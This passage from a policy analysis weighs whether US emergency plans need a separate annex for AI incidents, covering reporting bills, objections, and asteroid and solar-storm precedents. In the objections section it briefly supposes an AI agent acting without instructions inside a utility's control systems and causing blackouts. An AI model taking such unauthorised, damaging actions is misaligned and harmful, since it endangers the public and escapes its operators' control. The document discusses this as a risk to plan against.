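Most of the other bills concern reporting, but they send the reports to different places. The Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident to DHS. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report to the Commerce Department, which would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. S. 5601, the Senate bill on Pentagon suppliers, would give companies with at least $100 million in defence AI contracts 72 hours to report acute national security risks, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. If Congress passed all three, a company might have to report the same incident to three departments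 by three different deadlines. Legislation can therefore create the same confusion as overlapping plans, and it is harder to correct.

Some bills would strengthen agencies that an annex would rely on:

- The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would establish in law the NIST centre now called CAISSI and authorise $100 million a year for it through 2029. The centre has no authorisation from Congress at present, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.
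- The ROOT CAUSE Act would set up a board inside CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes it along with the SECURE IT Act, which would write DHS's existing responsibility for the information technology sector into law.
- S. 501, a Senate bill, would give HHS 180 days to write a national plan for public health threats from the misuse of AI, such as AI-designed pathogens, according to congress.wiki (2025). It is the nearest thing in Congress to an AI emergency plan, though it covers only one kind of harm.

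None of them names a lead agency for AI incidents in general. Outside Congress, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports and a federal power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Bills on AI have moved slowly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte and Trahan had split their draft into separate bills because a single one might have gone to as many as eight committees. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so adding a provision to it can be quicker. The 2022 requirement for a catastrophic annex became law that way. But a provision in a bill of several thousand pages may get little attention afterwards, which may partly explain why nobody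 can point to the annex.

A statute can be temporary too. The draft's audit and transparency rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

### Four objections to a separate annex

Nobody seems to have published a full case against an AI annex, but the arguments against one have respectable sources, including FEMA's doctrine, RAND's work on catastrophic risks and the Frontier Model Forum's preference for existing institutions.

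**Existing plans already cover the consequences of an AI incident.** People in a blackout need water, heat and working hospitals whether a storm, a hacker or an AI agent caused it. All-hazards planning rests on this idea, which is largely right. FEMA's *Catastrophic Incident Annex* (2008) had DHS and FEMA coordinate the response to any disaster, whatever its cause, that left state and local authorities unable to set up a command structure. An annex can't expand agencies' authority, but after a disaster declaration FEMA can assign them tasks that they might otherwise have no authority to perform, as GAO has pointed out.

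But unlike a hurricane, an AI agent may still be inside the utility's control systems when engineers try to restore power. Someone has to find and stop it, or the power may fail again. Nuclear accidents have an annex for a similar reason. Evacuees need the same beds as they would after a flood, but someone also has to deal with the reactor. The objection therefore rules out an annex that repeats the plans for food and shelter, but not a short one about the AI system.

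RAND's assessment largely treated AI as a cause of many different hazards. On this view, a separate annex for AI would be no more useful than one for electricity. Misuse fits the argument well. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to help make a pathogen, HHS and the FBI should follow the biological annex, with an extra page on how to reach the chatbot's developer. S. 501 takes roughly this approach.

The argument is weaker for an AI agent that acts on its own, because no other plan covers it. Computer networks are also involved in every hazard, and the government still found a plan for attacks on them useful. An AI annex with a narrow trigger could leave most misuse to the existing plans.

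The most serious objection to an AI annex is that more plans mean more confusion. It is serious because overlapping plans and directives have confused responders before, during Hurricane Katrina and again in the Crimson Contagion exercise. If an AI annex named one coordinator and the cyber plan named others for the same intrusion, the victim would be worse off than with no annex.

The annex would therefore have to state which plan takes priority, and it should give CISA and the FBI the same jobs they have under the cyber plan. If the drafters couldn't agree on that, a chapter in the cyber plan would be safer. The arrangements are already complicated without an annex, because several federal bodies receive reports of AI incidents or plan to, and no public document ranks them.

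**A plan written now may soon be obsolete.** An annex written in early 2026 would already use outdated names for NIST's testing centre and, under Trump's September order, for AI. Technical descriptions would go out of date even faster, and new editions of the annexes come out years apart.

The basic assignments change much more slowly. The FBI has investigated crimes through every generation of computer, and victims will still need a number to call, whatever the next models can do. Drafters could put those assignments in the main text and put contacts, thresholds and technical advice in appendices that CISA updates every year. The Kill Switch Act would similarly have CISA revise the definitions of covered companies and systems annually. This would work only if CISA made the updates, and its record with the cyber plan isn't encouraging.

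### Asteroids and solar storms

The government has also named lead agencies for disasters that no living official has managed, such as an asteroid strike or an extreme solar storm. No asteroid is known to have destroyed a city. The largest recorded solar storm was in 1859, before power grids existed, although a smaller one in March 1989 blacked out Quebec for about nine hours.

In 2008, Congress told the White House science office to recommend which agency should protect the country from an asteroid. The resulting plans, including a 2018 national strategy and its 2023 update, divide the work. NASA finds and tracks asteroids and warns the rest of the government. FEMA prepares for an impact on US territory, and the State Department helps inform other countries.

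Federal agencies divide responsibility for solar storms in a similar way. President Obama's Executive Order 13744 of October 2016 assigned civilian forecasts to the Commerce Department, whose National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration produces them, and military forecasts to the Defense Department. DHS coordinates the response to the damage. In 2019, DHS added an operating concept for when a storm is approaching.

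Congress had already supplied a legal power. Since 2015, the Energy Secretary has been able to order utilities to take emergency measures once the president declares a "grid security emergency", which can be due to a solar storm or a malicious electronic attack. Congress thus gave an agency power over private companies for an event that had never happened on the scale it feared. (Whether an AI agent acting without instructions can commit a "malicious act" is another question that lawyers should answer early.)

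In a February 2022 exercise, officials practised for an asteroid that would explode over Winston-Salem, North Carolina, about six months after its discovery. They had no way to launch a mission in time to deflect it. In April 2024, nearly 100 participants considered an asteroid with a 72 percent chance of hitting Earth in 14 years. The organisers found that the decision-making process was poorly understood and that nobody had defined plans for managing the disaster after an impact. This was the fifth exercise in a series that began in 2013, so naming the agencies had evidently not led them to finish the planning.

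The first federal exercise to cover a solar storm from forecast to response took place on 8 and 9 May 2024. It showed that agencies needed better forecasts, and warnings that explained the likely effects to non-specialists. The strongest solar storm in about 20 years arrived the next day. Power grids withstood it well, so the storm tested the warnings more than the response.

The asteroid warning system faced a test in early 2025, when astronomers calculated that asteroid 2024 YR4 had a more than 1 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, crossing the agreed threshold for an international warning. Officials had set that threshold years before, so nobody had to debate whether 1 percent was alarming enough. The warning went out in late January. The estimate rose to about 3 percent in February before new observations ruled out an impact.

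These cases suggest that the government can usefully name a lead without a precedent, at least for watching the hazard and giving the warning. They provide much less evidence about managing the disaster itself. Unlike NASA, which can track an asteroid without anyone's permission, CAISSI can see inside a developer's systems only if the developer lets it, so a warning threshold for AI would be of little use without a duty to report. Planners for AI do have several real incidents from 2026 to study, which is more than the asteroid planners had.

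### The politics

The Trump administration has resisted binding rules on AI. When Trump floated an "AI Force" in September 2026, he promised that the government would "cherish it, help it, and watch over it", while also looking for "BAD" (Graham, 2026, *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry*). But the administration doesn't oppose every form of control, as its dealings with Anthropic in June showed. It was also considering an independent watchdog for AI models, based on the body that oversees stockbrokers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

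This resistance is a much bigger obstacle to a statute than to an annex. An annex directs federal agencies and imposes nothing on companies, so a president who dislikes regulation could approve one without contradicting himself.

Trahan's complaint that the Super Intelligence Force lacks congressional authorisation may soon carry more weight in Congress, because Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Representative Josh Gottheimer, another Democrat, questioned whether the Force would produce concrete protections or serve as public relations, according to the Hindustan Times. Democrats will have enough seats to hold hearings and pass bills in the House, but to override a veto they would need up to 31 more votes there and 11 more in the Senate if every member voted. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation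 In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

Democrats also disagree about who should write the bills. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Semafor reporting cited by Lau and colleagues. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, the part of the June draft that covers safety and incident reports, and may proceed without Obernolte. More than two dozen House members have formed a caucus that plans to act as a "rapid-response body" when AI systems malfunction, using members' contacts to find out what happened. The caucus could inform Congress, but its members would be contacting the same few engineers as CISA and the FBI.

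FEMA may have trouble taking on another plan. GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) warned in August that staff cuts and a lack of planning might affect the agency's readiness for its existing work. FEMA and CISA both now belong to DHS, but reform could separate them. NEMA, the association of state emergency management directors, reported in *Legislative Update MY26* (2026) that a House bill to make FEMA a cabinet-level agency was gaining support early in the year. If FEMA left DHS, the Secretary of Homeland Security could no longer settle a dispute between FEMA, which maintains the annexes, and CISA, the agency most likely to lead under an AI annex.
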